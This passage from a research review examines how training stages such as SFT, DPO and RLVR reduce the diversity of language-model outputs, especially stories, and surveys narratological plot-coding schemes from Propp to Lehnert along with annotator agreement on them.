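The advantage of sentence matching is uncertain. With 90 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 for whole-answer embeddings and from 0.45 to 0.7 for sentence matching. The annotators also agreed only weakly about meaning (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.329, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which limits how well any measure could match their ratings. The researchers left out pairs with extremely high or low embedding similarity, which tends to lower correlations. They also edited some answers to vary the form while keeping the content, which may have weakened any link between embeddings and form.

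Still, the choice between the two measures can change a conclusion. In the same paper, the embedding distance between different developers' models shrank by 10.0% from 2024 to 2026, while the sentence-matching distance grew by 9.6%.

### Novelty compared with existing text

Some studies compare a model's text with existing writing instead of with the model's other outputs, which measures novelty rather than variety. Researchers still often cite these studies as evidence about homogenization, and two of them report conflicting effects of post-training.

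Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, searched 900 million web documents for word sequences from each text. For each length L in a range, they calculated the share of the text's words that were not part of any matching sequence of L or more words. The sum of these shares is the text's Creativity Index. In novel writing, models trained with what the paper calls RLHF scored 30.1% lower on average than their base versions. When close paraphrases also counted as matches, the drop was only 8.9%, which suggests that training mainly affected the exact wording.

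Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, found an increase instead. They define originality, o, as the share of n-grams that do not appear in the model's training data, and have GPT-4o rate quality, q. Novelty is the harmonic mean of the two, 2oq/(o + q), which is low if either is low. The table compares OLMo-7B before and after post-training, using five-word n-grams to measure originality.

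| Task | Originality, before → after | Quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a short story | 0.374 → 0.422 | 0.766 → 0.852 |
| Writing a line of poetry | 0.413 → 0.705 | 0.394 → 0.617 |
| Solving a problem with everyday objects | 0.520 → 0.559 | 0.458 → 0.620 |

Originality rose as well, so the adjustment for quality does not explain the disagreement. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that it comes from the choice of reference text, since they searched the model's own training data and Lu and colleagues searched a general web collection. The tasks may also matter, because a line of verse leaves less room for stock phrases than several paragraphs of a novel. The increase was found in only one pair of models. Neither study isolates the effect of preference tuning, since both compare base models with finished assistants.

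It is also unclear how much n-gram novelty has to do with creativity. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 8,618 ratings from 26 professional writers, who judged phrases from *New Yorker* fiction and from passages by language models. A phrase counted as creative if a writer found it novel, sensible on its own and fitting in its context. An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds that a phrase was judged creative, but the writers judged only about 9% of the quarter of phrases with the highest n-gram novelty to be creative. This low share is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems, because the writers marked only 7% of phrases as novel, so most phrases would fail the test however rare their wording.

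A more serious problem is that phrases with higher n-gram novelty were less likely to fit their context in passages by two OLMo models, but not in human writing. The writers rated the human line "Even when you're here, you're not here" as creative despite its common wording. A line by GPT-5 about a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs" had high n-gram novelty, but the writers judged that it did not fit its context. A change in n-gram novelty after training is therefore hard to interpret without a separate check of quality.

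### Choices that affect the result

A diversity score means little unless researchers state what they compared and how they produced it. They have to specify the unit of text, because sentences can vary even when the stories all follow the same plot. Measuring the diversity of plots requires describing the events in each story instead of its words.

Researchers also have to specify which texts they are comparing. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, took one answer to each of 10,000 prompts per task, which measures variety across prompts. Karouzos and colleagues took sixteen answers to each prompt, which measures within-model diversity, the variety among a model's answers to the same prompt. A model that had a different story for each prompt but repeated it every time could score well on the first measure and would show no diversity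 on the second. Guo and colleagues also found that text can be diverse in one respect without being diverse in another. The correlation was 0.13 between variety of vocabulary and of grammar, −0.14 between vocabulary and meaning, and 0.55 between grammar and meaning.

A prompt that names the hero and the setting leaves less room for variation than "Write a story". Base models often need sample answers in the prompt, and they may copy the style of those samples. Sampling settings also affect measured diversity. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature makes the comparison more controlled, but it probably understates how varied the base model's output is in normal use.

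Diversity measurements also have to control for length. EAD is one way to do this, but Guo and colleagues use a simpler method. They draw 40,000 n-grams at random from each set and count the distinct ones.

Researchers also need a rule for handling failed outputs, because these account for some of a base model's extra variety. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* discards answers that are irrelevant, unfinished or mixed with stray material such as logs. This removed 9% to 24% of the answers from base models, but usually less than 4% of those from post-trained models.

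## Comparing the same model before and after each training stage

The best evidence about what causes homogenization comes from comparing checkpoints of one model from before and after a training stage. If experimenters prompt and sample both checkpoints the same way, any difference between them comes from that stage.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarize text and found that RLHF made the summaries more alike, in both wording and meaning, than SFT alone did. The finding covers only summaries, where readers want little variety, and doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* examined each step in a controlled setup. SFT and reward-based training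 had different effects on the spread of a model's next-token predictions and on the variety of its finished outputs, so a single measure can miss some of a stage's effects.

Later work confirms that the decline continues through the whole pipeline. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compared four checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on 300 prompts, with ten answers to each. Diversity fell at every step from the base model to SFT, DPO and the final model, as the researchers had preregistered. Their score is based on how poorly a language model predicts each new answer when given the earlier ones. The score agrees with embedding distance on the same answers, and this agreement is more informative because the score uses no embeddings. Diversity can also fall gradually within a stage. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of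 a model's responses fell continuously during RLHF, although some of the rewards in that training compared answers with a known correct one.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, with 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, 15 tasks and 16 answers to each prompt. The tasks include summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. All the checkpoints descend from one base model by three routes:

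- The Think models went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the traces. DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs followed, then RLVR.
- The Instruct models went through the same three stages with different data. Their SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning traces, and their DPO used about 260,000 pairs.
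- The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how much each stage changed the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
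| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

SFT removed the most variety in both of the longer routes. DPO then removed over a third of the remaining variety in the Instruct models, compared with about a tenth in the Think models. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affect where the narrowing happens. Two teachers with similar styles produce a sharp drop at SFT, leaving little for DPO to remove.

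That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the Instruct models started their SFT from the Think model that had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model. The 38% is therefore the net result of a 62% loss and a partial recovery, and it doesn't show how much variety the broader data would have removed from the base model. The two routes also used different preference pairs.

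The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety. On story prompts, these models kept essentially all of the base model's variety, but a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Their training did not reward good stories and seems to have left their storytelling unchanged. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the RL-Zero model trained on general tasks kept only 49% of the base model's variety, even though it had skipped both SFT and DPO.

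### Stories and contested values

For stories, Karouzos and colleagues used 500 prompts from the WritingPrompts collection. The effective number of outputs in the table is the Vendi score. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, judged how often each model's story was better than the base model's.

| | Embedding distance | Effective outputs out of 16 | Preferred to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | – |
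| Think, after SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 0.199 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.225 | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 0.202 | 2.6 | 97.3% |

SFT accounts for 88% of the total fall in embedding distance in the Think models and 78% in the Instruct models, while DPO accounts for 10% and 15%, respectively. The wording of the stories, as measured by EAD, became more varied.

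Most of the improvement in quality also came with SFT. Win rates against a base model are weak evidence of quality, however, because the base model may not write a story at all. The judge may also favor a familiar style, because some of the example answers used to train the Instruct models came from GPT-4.1, a model closely related to the judge. Karouzos and colleagues treat the judge's results on creative writing as supplementary.

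On PRISM, a set of prompts that tests whether models give a single perspective on contested topics, embedding distance fell by 78% in both the Think and Instruct routes, and the effective number of answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6. SFT accounted for 75 percentage points of the drop in distance in the Think models and 65 in the Instruct models, while DPO accounted for 3 and 11. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the collapse in the Think models to their learning from only two teachers. But the Instruct models learned from more sources and ended up just as narrow, perhaps partly because they started from the Think checkpoint.

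A fall in embedding distance doesn't show that opinions disappeared. Sixteen answers that each survey both sides of an argument would score as low as sixteen that all take the same side. The measure based on contradiction and entailment fell much less, from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in the final Think model and 0.95 in the final Instruct model. Karouzos and colleagues say their measures cannot identify which perspectives a model has lost.

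The researchers checked whether sampling temperature or reasoning could explain the gap. The base model's effective number of stories was 6.9 at the shared temperature of 0.6 and 7.9 at its recommended temperature, so the shared setting slightly understates the gap. To test whether reasoning pushed stories toward a template, the researchers also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. The embedding distance between stories rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, still less than half the base model's.

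Karouzos and colleagues conclude from this second check that switching off reasoning does not restore diversity on any task. Their results for summaries of Reddit posts seem to contradict this. With reasoning off, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries were also much worse, beating the reference summary 12.5% of the time instead of 38.2%, so some of the added variety probably came from errors.

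### Continuing human stories

Measures of distance between whole stories don't capture how each story develops. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four checkpoints of OLMo 32B the openings of human stories and compared the models' continuations with the originals. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 by recruited writers in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and sampled five continuations from each checkpoint at each cut.

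They measured thematic rhythm by calculating an embedding for every sentence, finding the distance from each sentence to the next, and dividing the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. A story that lingers on one subject and then changes abruptly scores high, while one that moves on in even steps scores low. They measured style with embeddings designed to ignore content. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*.

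| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of thematic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variance of style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The final model changes subject slightly faster than the human writers did, but at a more regular pace. The difference in rhythm is modest, and even the base model's pace is more regular than that of the human writers. Li and colleagues did not test whether readers notice the difference.

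The change in style is much larger. The base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors' did. SFT brought the variance down to a little below the human level, and DPO cut it to half the human level, so most of the drop below that level came from preference tuning. RLVR made little difference to either measure.

Emotion followed a similar pattern. A classifier labeled about 20% of sentences in the human continuations as expressing conflict, compared with 47% for the base model and 7.5% for the final one. Between the base and final models, surprise and curiosity fell from 33% to 13% (21% for humans), while emotionally neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45% (29% for humans). Sadness and warmth stayed comparatively stable after SFT.

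Besides losing random variation, the tuned model adapted its style less to the text it was continuing. The human collections differed from one another by up to 0.61 on a measure of distance between style distributions, where zero means they match. The final model's continuations of those collections differed by at most 0.01, so it continued *New Yorker* stories and amateur stories in nearly the same style.

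Li and colleagues argue that tuning differs from good editing, although editors also cut melodrama and smooth out erratic prose. If tuning worked like editing, its results should approach the human level, but they pass it and end up farther from it than before tuning, on the muted side. The tuned model also departs most from *The New Yorker*, even though that collection is professionally edited.

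The first reply is overstated. By the paper's own figures, conflict was 27 percentage points above the human level in the base model and about 12 points below it in the final model, so tuning overshot but still brought conflict closer to the human level. Surprise and curiosity also ended closer, and neutral sentences were equally far off before and after. The second reply is stronger, especially for style, where the distance from *The New Yorker* doubled between the base model and DPO. Still, the experiment has no unedited drafts, so it can't show what editing does to a story.

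The overshoot in emotion may also be specific to OLMo. Li and colleagues compared base and finished versions of three other models. For *The New Yorker*, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 68% to 39% in Qwen2.5-32B, from 68% to 35% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 55% to 33% in Gemma 3 12B. The human figure is 41%, so all three finished versions were closer to it than their base versions were. OLMo's final figure was about 20%.

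The variance in style among the five continuations of the same opening is the most useful result for judging which stage narrows a model. It fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT and to about 40% after DPO. Preference tuning therefore removed more of this variance than SFT did, the reverse of the result for stories from Olmo 3 7B. The comparison between SFT and DPO is also cleaner, because both checkpoints received the same instruction in the same chat format. The base model received only the raw opening of the story, so its difference from the SFT model combines the effects of training and prompt format.

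### When poor outputs don't count

Both experiments count variety that comes from a base model's failed outputs as diversity. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that excludes this variety, called effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form, it is the number of acceptable outputs that differ in meaning, divided by the total number of outputs.

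They first applied it to programs, where a computer can check both conditions. They wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts that specify the input but not what the program should do with it. A program counts as valid if it runs without errors on every test input, and two programs count as the same if they always give the same results. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 run and all 8 do different things. Its score is 8/32, or 0.25. If a tuned model also writes 32 programs, of which 24 run, but those 24 do only 12 different things, its score is 12/32, or 0.375. The tuned model scores higher, even though it repeats itself more, because it gives the user 12 distinct working programs instead of 8.

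Shypula and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than SFT models on effective diversity. Among valid programs alone, however, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates. Tuning narrowed the range of working programs but increased their number enough to raise effective diversity overall.

Stories have no equivalent of a program that runs, so the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini to rate each story's quality and the similarity of each pair, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The effective distance between stories a and b is

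d(a, b) = V(a) × V(b) × (1 − Sim(a, b)),

where V is quality and Sim is similarity. Two weak stories with a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.3 score 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.11. Two good stories with a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.75 score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.20, almost twice as much, although they are far more alike.

The size of this advantage depends on how heavily the formula penalizes poor quality. The formula multiplies the difference between the stories by both quality ratings. If it multiplied by their average instead, the weak pair would score 0.28 and the good pair 0.23, reversing the order. Effective diversity is a reasonable estimate of how much usable variety a person gets, but a higher score does not mean that a model produces a wider range of stories.

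Shypula and colleagues report that preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity on stories than both base and SFT models, but their detailed scores support only the comparison with base models. The table averages those scores over two sizes each of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 and three prompt formats, using the Tülu versions for SFT and DPO. Both rows are scored from 0 to 100.

| | Base | SFT | DPO |
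|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between stories, ignoring quality | 72.9 | 58.6 | 41.6 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 9.1 | 16.9 | 16.9 |

SFT nearly doubled effective diversity. DPO left the average unchanged, with effective diversity rising in six of the twelve comparisons and falling in the other six. The reinforcement-learning versions of Tülu 3 averaged 18.5, compared with 19.4 for their SFT versions. Based on these figures, DPO made stories better but more alike, and the two effects roughly cancel out in the formula for effective diversity.

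Karouzos and colleagues handle failed outputs differently. They measure the diversity of all answers, then of correct answers only, to see how much of the loss remains when incorrect answers are excluded. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, for example, the distance between all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, and the distance between correct answers fell from 0.135 to 0.050. Most of the loss therefore remained when only correct answers were counted.

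They estimate that real narrowing, rather than the removal of errors, accounts for 83% of the loss on tasks that require following precise instructions and 57–64% on mathematics. On two sets of programming problems, it accounts for 38% (MBPP) and under 10% (HumanEval). These shares are approximate, since the average distances in the same paper imply about 65% for MBPP. The calculation also leaves out any problem that a model did not solve at least twice, so the base model's correct answers come from a smaller and probably easier set of problems.

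Shypula and colleagues test whether a user ends up with more outputs that are both good and distinct, while Karouzos and colleagues test whether the good outputs have become more alike. Both can be true, as they were for programs. No one has made the second calculation for stories, because it would require a reliable way to decide which of the base model's stories are acceptable.

### How much of the loss is due to preference tuning

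The training stage that removes the most variety from stories differs between models. The table shows each loss as a share of the base model's variety. The measures differ from row to row, so the useful comparison is between stages within a row.

| Models and measure | Lost at SFT | Lost at DPO | DPO's share of what SFT had left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think, embedding distance | 56% | 6% | 15% |
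| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, embedding distance | 49% | 9% | 18% |
| Tülu 2, differences rated by a model | 22% | 9% | 11% |
| Tülu 3, differences rated by a model | 17% | 40% | 48% |
| OLMo 32B, style for the same opening | 17% | about 40% | about half |

Even after SFT, DPO reduced variety in every row. Preference tuning is therefore a cause of narrowing in these models. It was the main cause in Tülu 3 and OLMo 32B but a minor one in Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 2. RLVR had little further effect on stories in either Olmo experiment.

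The differences between rows fit the idea that broad SFT data leave more variety for DPO to remove, but they don't prove it. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 also differ in their base models, preference pairs and training settings. None of these experiments varied only the SFT data, and none applied DPO directly to a base model. All five rows involve DPO, so they provide no direct evidence about RLHF, the method in the comparison by Kirk and colleagues.

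SFT and DPO also tend to remove different kinds of variety. Much of the variety a base model loses at SFT is the kind few users would want, such as text that isn't a story or prose that veers between styles, which is why usable variety can double at the same stage. By the time DPO begins, the model already writes recognizable stories, so the variety it loses is more likely to be variety among acceptable stories. A small percentage lost at DPO could therefore matter more to a reader than a larger one lost at SFT.

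Preference tuning may also have indirectly caused some of the diversity loss at SFT, since DeepSeek-R1, one of the two teachers for the Think models, was partly trained on preference-based rewards. Measuring that effect would require training two copies of the same base model, one on answers from a preference-tuned teacher and the other on equally varied answers from a teacher without preference tuning.

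## Narratology's formal methods for describing plot

The checkpoint comparisons measured wording, overall meaning, style and emotion, but none recorded what happens in a story. Narratology, the study of narrative structure, has several methods for describing a plot separately from its wording.

### Story and telling

Narratologists separate the events of a story, in the order they happen, from the way a text presents them. A detective novel often opens with the discovery of a body, although the murder happened earlier. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) traces the distinction through its successive names, from *fabula* and *sujet* in Russian to *histoire* and *récit* in French and "story" and "discourse" in English.

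Gérard Genette's *Narrative Discourse*, which appeared in French in 1972, describes three ways in which the telling can depart from the events:

- **Order** is whether the text follows the sequence of events. Suppose five events happen in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a story tells them as 4, 1, 2, 3, 5. Three of the ten possible pairs are out of order, which gives a score of 0.3. A story told entirely backwards would score 1.
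- **Duration** is how much text each stretch of time gets. A scene follows events closely, a summary covers years in a sentence, an ellipsis skips time, and a pause stops the action for description. Two stories can be compared by how much of their text goes to each.
- **Frequency** is how often the text tells an event compared with how often it happens. A narrator can return to one quarrel five times, or cover hundreds of evenings with "every night he lit the lamp".

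Stories with the same events can differ on all three, so a study of plot has to code events separately from their telling.

### Propp's functions

The best-known scheme for coding events comes from the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp. While reading Aleksandr Afanas'ev's collection of folktales, he noticed several about a persecuted stepdaughter. In one she meets Frost in the forest, in another a wood goblin, and in a third a bear, and each tests and rewards her. Afanas'ev had treated these as different tales, but Propp recalls in *Theory and History of Folklore* that he decided they were the same tale because the characters' actions were the same.

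*Morphology of the Folktale* (Propp, 1968; first published in Russian in 1928) applied this idea to 100 of Afanas'ev's fairy tales. Its unit of analysis is the narrative function, an action defined by its role in the plot, regardless of who performs it. The same act can therefore serve different functions. For example, when a father gives the hero 100 rubles and the hero buys a wise cat with them, the gift sets up later events. Money given for bravery at the end of a tale is instead a reward.

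Propp made four claims about fairy tales: their functions stay constant whoever carries them out, the number of functions is limited, the functions always come in the same order, and all fairy tales share one structure. He listed 31 functions.

| Part of the tale | Functions, in order |
|---|---|
| Preparation | someone leaves home; a prohibition; its violation; the villain seeks information; the villain gets it; a trick; the victim falls for it |
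| Trouble | villainy or lack; the hero learns of it; the hero decides to act; departure |
| Magical help | a donor tests the hero; the hero responds; the hero gets a magical agent; journey to another kingdom |
| Conflict | struggle; the hero receives a mark; victory; the villainy or lack is put right |
| Homecoming | return; pursuit; rescue; arrival unrecognized |
| Resolution | a false hero's claims; a difficult task; its solution; recognition; exposure of the false hero; the hero's new appearance; punishment; wedding |

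No tale has to contain all 31 functions, and leaving some out does not change the order of the rest. Five functions could come in 120 orders, but Propp's scheme allows only one. Tales often complicate this order by repeating a group of functions three times, and longer tales do so by joining several "moves", each starting from a new villainy or lack.

Propp also described seven roles: hero, villain, donor, helper, princess (together with her father), dispatcher and false hero. A character can fill more than one role, and several characters can share the same role.

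### The distance between two tales

Once a coder has turned stories into sequences of functions, a computer can compare any two by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Here that number is divided by the length of the longer sequence, so the distance is 0 for identical sequences and 1 for sequences with no functions in common.

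In one short tale, a dragon carries off a tsar's daughter, and a soldier sets out, fights the dragon, kills it and comes home with her. In another, a tsar falls ill and nobody in the kingdom has a cure. A soldier sets out and meets an old woman, who tests him by asking for his last piece of bread. He shares it, she gives him a flask of healing water, and he takes it home.

| Level of coding | Dragon tale | Healing-water tale | Edit distance |
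|---|---|---|---|
| Propp's functions | villainy, departure, struggle, victory, return | lack, departure, donor's test, magical agent, return | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Villainy and lack merged | trouble, departure, struggle, victory, return | trouble, departure, donor's test, magical agent, return | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Struggle and test merged, victory and magical agent merged | trouble, departure, trial, success, return | trouble, departure, trial, success, return | 0 |

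The tales are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how finely they divide events into categories, and that is enough to turn mostly different codings into identical ones. None of the three levels of detail is wrong, and merging villainy and lack is close to Propp's own practice, since either can start the main action.

A plot description can also be more detailed than a list of Propp's 31 functions. Propp lists 19 forms of villainy, including kidnapping, ruining crops, casting a spell and declaring war, and gives them all the letter A, with a number to tell them apart. Two tales from Propp's collection show how much these numbers matter. In the first, which *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) uses to illustrate the method, a dragon kidnaps a tsar's three daughters. Three heroes fight the dragon, rescue the daughters and receive a reward.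 In the second, a labourer called Shabarsha threatens to evict some devils from a lake unless they pay rent, then tricks them out of all their gold.

Leaving out the preparatory functions, the two tales have the same sequence of Propp's letters, except that the dragon tale ends with a reward. The edit distance is 1/9, or 0.11, so by this measure a heroic rescue and a comic swindle have almost the same plot. If the comparison also includes the numbers Propp uses to mark variants of each function, five more positions differ and the distance rises to 6/9, or 0.67.

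A more detailed scheme for coding plots is not always more useful. Propp criticized an earlier scholar, Roman Volkov, for transcribing tales with about 250 signs and learning only that similar tales resemble each other. With enough categories, no two stories would match. Anyone claiming that a model tells "the same story" therefore needs to specify the level of detail at which the stories match, and the claim is more convincing if it holds at several levels.

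The measured distance also depends on the formula. Edit distance counts every substitution equally, although swapping a villainy for a lack changes a story less than swapping a victory for a defeat. One alternative ignores order. It divides the number of functions two tales share by the number that appear in either, then subtracts the result from 1. The dragon and healing-water tales share two functions out of eight, so their distance is 0.75 instead of 0.6.

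### Lévi-Strauss's objection

In a 1960 review of Propp's book, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss criticized the single underlying tale as, in words Propp quotes, so vague and general an abstraction that it reveals nothing about why so many different tales exist. Lévi-Strauss also objected to separating form from content and, according to *ProppML* (Yarlott and Finlayson, 2016), argued that Propp's criteria let some content back in anyway.

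Lévi-Strauss preferred to look beneath the sequence of events for pairs of opposites, such as life and death or male and female, and for whatever mediates between them. A coder using this method would list each story's oppositions and measure how much the lists overlap, regardless of order. Alan Dundes notes in his introduction to the 1968 edition of the *Morphology* that other analysts can replicate a sequence of functions more easily than a set of hidden oppositions.

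In reply, Propp conceded that the scheme does not explain why tales differ and that only historical research could do so. But he denied that it was vague, since it came from detailed comparison of actual tales, and denied having later abandoned it for history, as Lévi-Strauss had suggested. Meletinsky (1974), in *Typological Study of the Folktale*, supports Propp on the last point, noting that the original manuscript already included an attempt at a historical explanation, which Propp later expanded into a separate book. Some of the quarrel was linguistic. Propp misunderstood some of the French expressions in the review, according to Guister (2019) in *The spectre of formalism*.

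Propp's code was designed to bring out what tales have in common, so using it to measure homogenization will understate how much stories differ.

### Other ways to code a plot

Later theorists kept the idea of an abstract code but chose different things to record.

Algirdas Julien Greimas's *Structural Semantics* (1966) reduces Propp's roles to six, called actants. A subject pursues an object, a sender starts the pursuit, a receiver benefits from it, a helper assists and an opponent resists. An actant does not have to be a person, so the opponent could be a storm or the hero's own fear. To compare two stories, a coder can count how many of the six roles are filled differently.

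Tzvetan Todorov, who coined the word "narratology", described a minimal plot in which something upsets a stable situation and some action then brings about a new equilibrium, similar but not identical to the old one. Nearly any story with a resolved conflict fits this pattern, so we learn little by finding it. It would be more informative to compare what upsets the balance in each story and how far the ending differs from the beginning.

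Claude Bremond objected that Propp's fixed order hides the choices in a plot. In a Proppian tale the hero who fights the villain wins, but a storyteller could have let the hero lose. In the scheme Bremond set out in a 1966 essay, each situation opens a possibility that the characters may or may not act on, and if they act, they may succeed or fail. Each possibility therefore has three outcomes (inaction, success or failure), and a plot with three possibilities has 27 routes through it. The distance between two stories is the number of possibilities that have different outcomes in each.

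This scheme suits the study of mode collapse because it records possible outcomes as well as actual ones. If the hero succeeds in 90% of a model's stories and fails in 10%, the effective number of outcomes at that point is 1.38 out of a possible 2. The scheme also distinguishes a model that always tells quest stories from one whose quests always succeed.

In an essay from the same year, Roland Barthes distinguished nuclei, the events that decide the course of a story, from catalysers, the events that fill the space between them. When a telephone rings, answering it or ignoring it is a nucleus, because the story could go either way. Crossing the room and putting down a cigarette on the way to the phone are catalysers. A researcher could calculate one distance for nuclei and another for catalysers, which would show whether a set of stories varies in its main events or only in its incidental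 ones. This is difficult because coders have to judge which events are consequential.

Wendy Lehnert designed plot units, published in 1981, to help computers summarize stories. A coder marks each character's positive events, negative events and mental states, then links them according to whether one motivates, brings about or ends another. For example, if a loss motivates a plan, and the plan leads to a gain that cancels the loss, the three form a problem-solving unit. Researchers can then compare stories by the units they contain and how those units connect.

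Applying four of these schemes to the dragon and healing-water tales gives different distances.

| Scheme | Dragon tale | Healing-water tale | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greimas | subject: soldier; object: princess; sender and receiver: tsar; opponent: dragon; no helper | subject: soldier; object: healing water; sender and receiver: tsar; helper: old woman; no opponent | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Todorov | order, disruption, order restored | order, disruption, order restored | 0 |
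| Bremond | chance to help taken, attempt succeeds | chance to help taken, attempt succeeds | 0 |
| Lehnert | loss, plan, gain that cancels the loss | loss, plan, gain that cancels the loss | 0 |

A zero in this table means that the tales match on what the scheme records, at the level of detail used here, though they may differ in other ways. A set of stories could therefore have homogeneous outcomes but varied character roles, and researchers would need at least two schemes to detect both.

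### Agreement between annotators

A distance between coded plots means little if two people code the same story differently. *Objectivity and reproducibility of Proppian narrative annotations* (Bod, Fisseni and colleagues, 2012) tested this by giving nine students a 45-minute introduction to Propp's system and asking them to code tales from Afanas'ev's collection. No two students produced the same sequence for any of the three tales reported. They marked an average of 13.4 functions per tale, while Propp had marked six and eight in the two tales that allowed a comparison.

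The students also disagreed about roles. Their instructions described the hero as someone "who is good", which does not fit Shabarsha well, and one student made the little devil the hero and Shabarsha the villain. In a second experiment, the researchers told six new students which characters filled which roles. The average fell to 6.8 functions per tale, close to Propp's figures, but the sequences still did not match.

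The edit distance used in the worked example can also measure these disagreements. For *Ivanko the Bear's Son*, one of the tales in the second experiment, the distance between two students' codings averages 0.50 across all fifteen pairs of students and ranges from 0.22 to 0.83. On average, two students' codings of this one tale differed almost as much as the codings of the dragon and healing-water tales do.

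In *Annotating with Propp's Morphology of the Folktale*, Fisseni, Kurji and Löwe (2014) reported four further experiments and concluded that people can learn to apply Propp's system reliably to simple tales, but only with significant training.

*ProppLearner* (Finlayson, 2015) describes a much more intensive effort, in which trained annotators coded 15 of Propp's tales, totaling 18,862 words. Their agreement on functions, measured by F1 score (0 for no matches, 1 for complete agreement), was only 0.22 when annotations had to match exactly, but 0.71 when passages that overlapped by more than half counted as matches.

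The gap arises partly because Propp's functions often have no clear location in the text. In *Nikita the Tanner*, the tsar begs Nikita to fight a dragon and Nikita refuses. The tsar then sends five thousand children to plead with him, and Nikita weeps and wraps himself in hemp and pitch for the fight. Propp's coding includes the hero's decision to act, but no sentence in the tale states it, so annotators had to attach the function to a nearby event. The higher figure is more relevant to edit distance, which uses only the identity and order of functions, not the exact boundaries of passages.

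Yarlott and Finlayson gave two annotators about 30 hours of initial training and had them code the same 15 tales again with a more complete scheme. Exact agreement was 0.27, rising to 0.76 when any overlap counted. They report a kappa of 0.92 for the identity of the functions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the annotators already had Propp's list of the functions in each tale and mostly had to find them, so the 0.92 doesn't show that two people would independently choose the same functions for a new story, which has no such list.

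Adapting the functions to a modern genre may not reduce agreement between coders. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, report a kappa of about 0.83 between two experts who applied 34 revised functions to paragraph-length passages of Chinese web fiction. Coding a whole novel would be harder, however.

Some evidence suggests that the functions reflect regularities in the tales and not only Propp's reading of them. Finlayson wrote a program that grouped events from the annotated tales by similarity, and it recovered villainy or lack, struggle and victory, and reward with F1 scores above 0.8. This evidence isn't fully independent, because the program's rules for similarity came from Propp's descriptions and the program relied on people's annotations of who did what to whom.

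Those annotations covered 18 kinds of information, from parts of speech to Propp's functions. They took over 3,000 hours and cost more than $125,000. Annotating thousands of model-written stories this carefully by hand is impractical, which gives researchers a strong reason to use language models as annotators.

Coding errors can bias the results in either direction. Random errors make a set of stories look more varied than it is, while a coder who labels too many stories as quests makes it look more uniform. If the errors affected human and model stories equally, a comparison between them could still be fair. But literary fiction often leaves important events implied, as *Nikita the Tanner* does with the hero's decision. If that makes human stories harder to code, they could look more varied because coders made more mistakes on them.

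### Stock plots in human stories

Propp found a single structure in all 100 tales, even though many human storytellers had passed them on. If a researcher applied his method to 100 chatbot stories and also found a single structure, that alone would not show that the model had collapsed, because the stories might belong to a genre with a stock plot.

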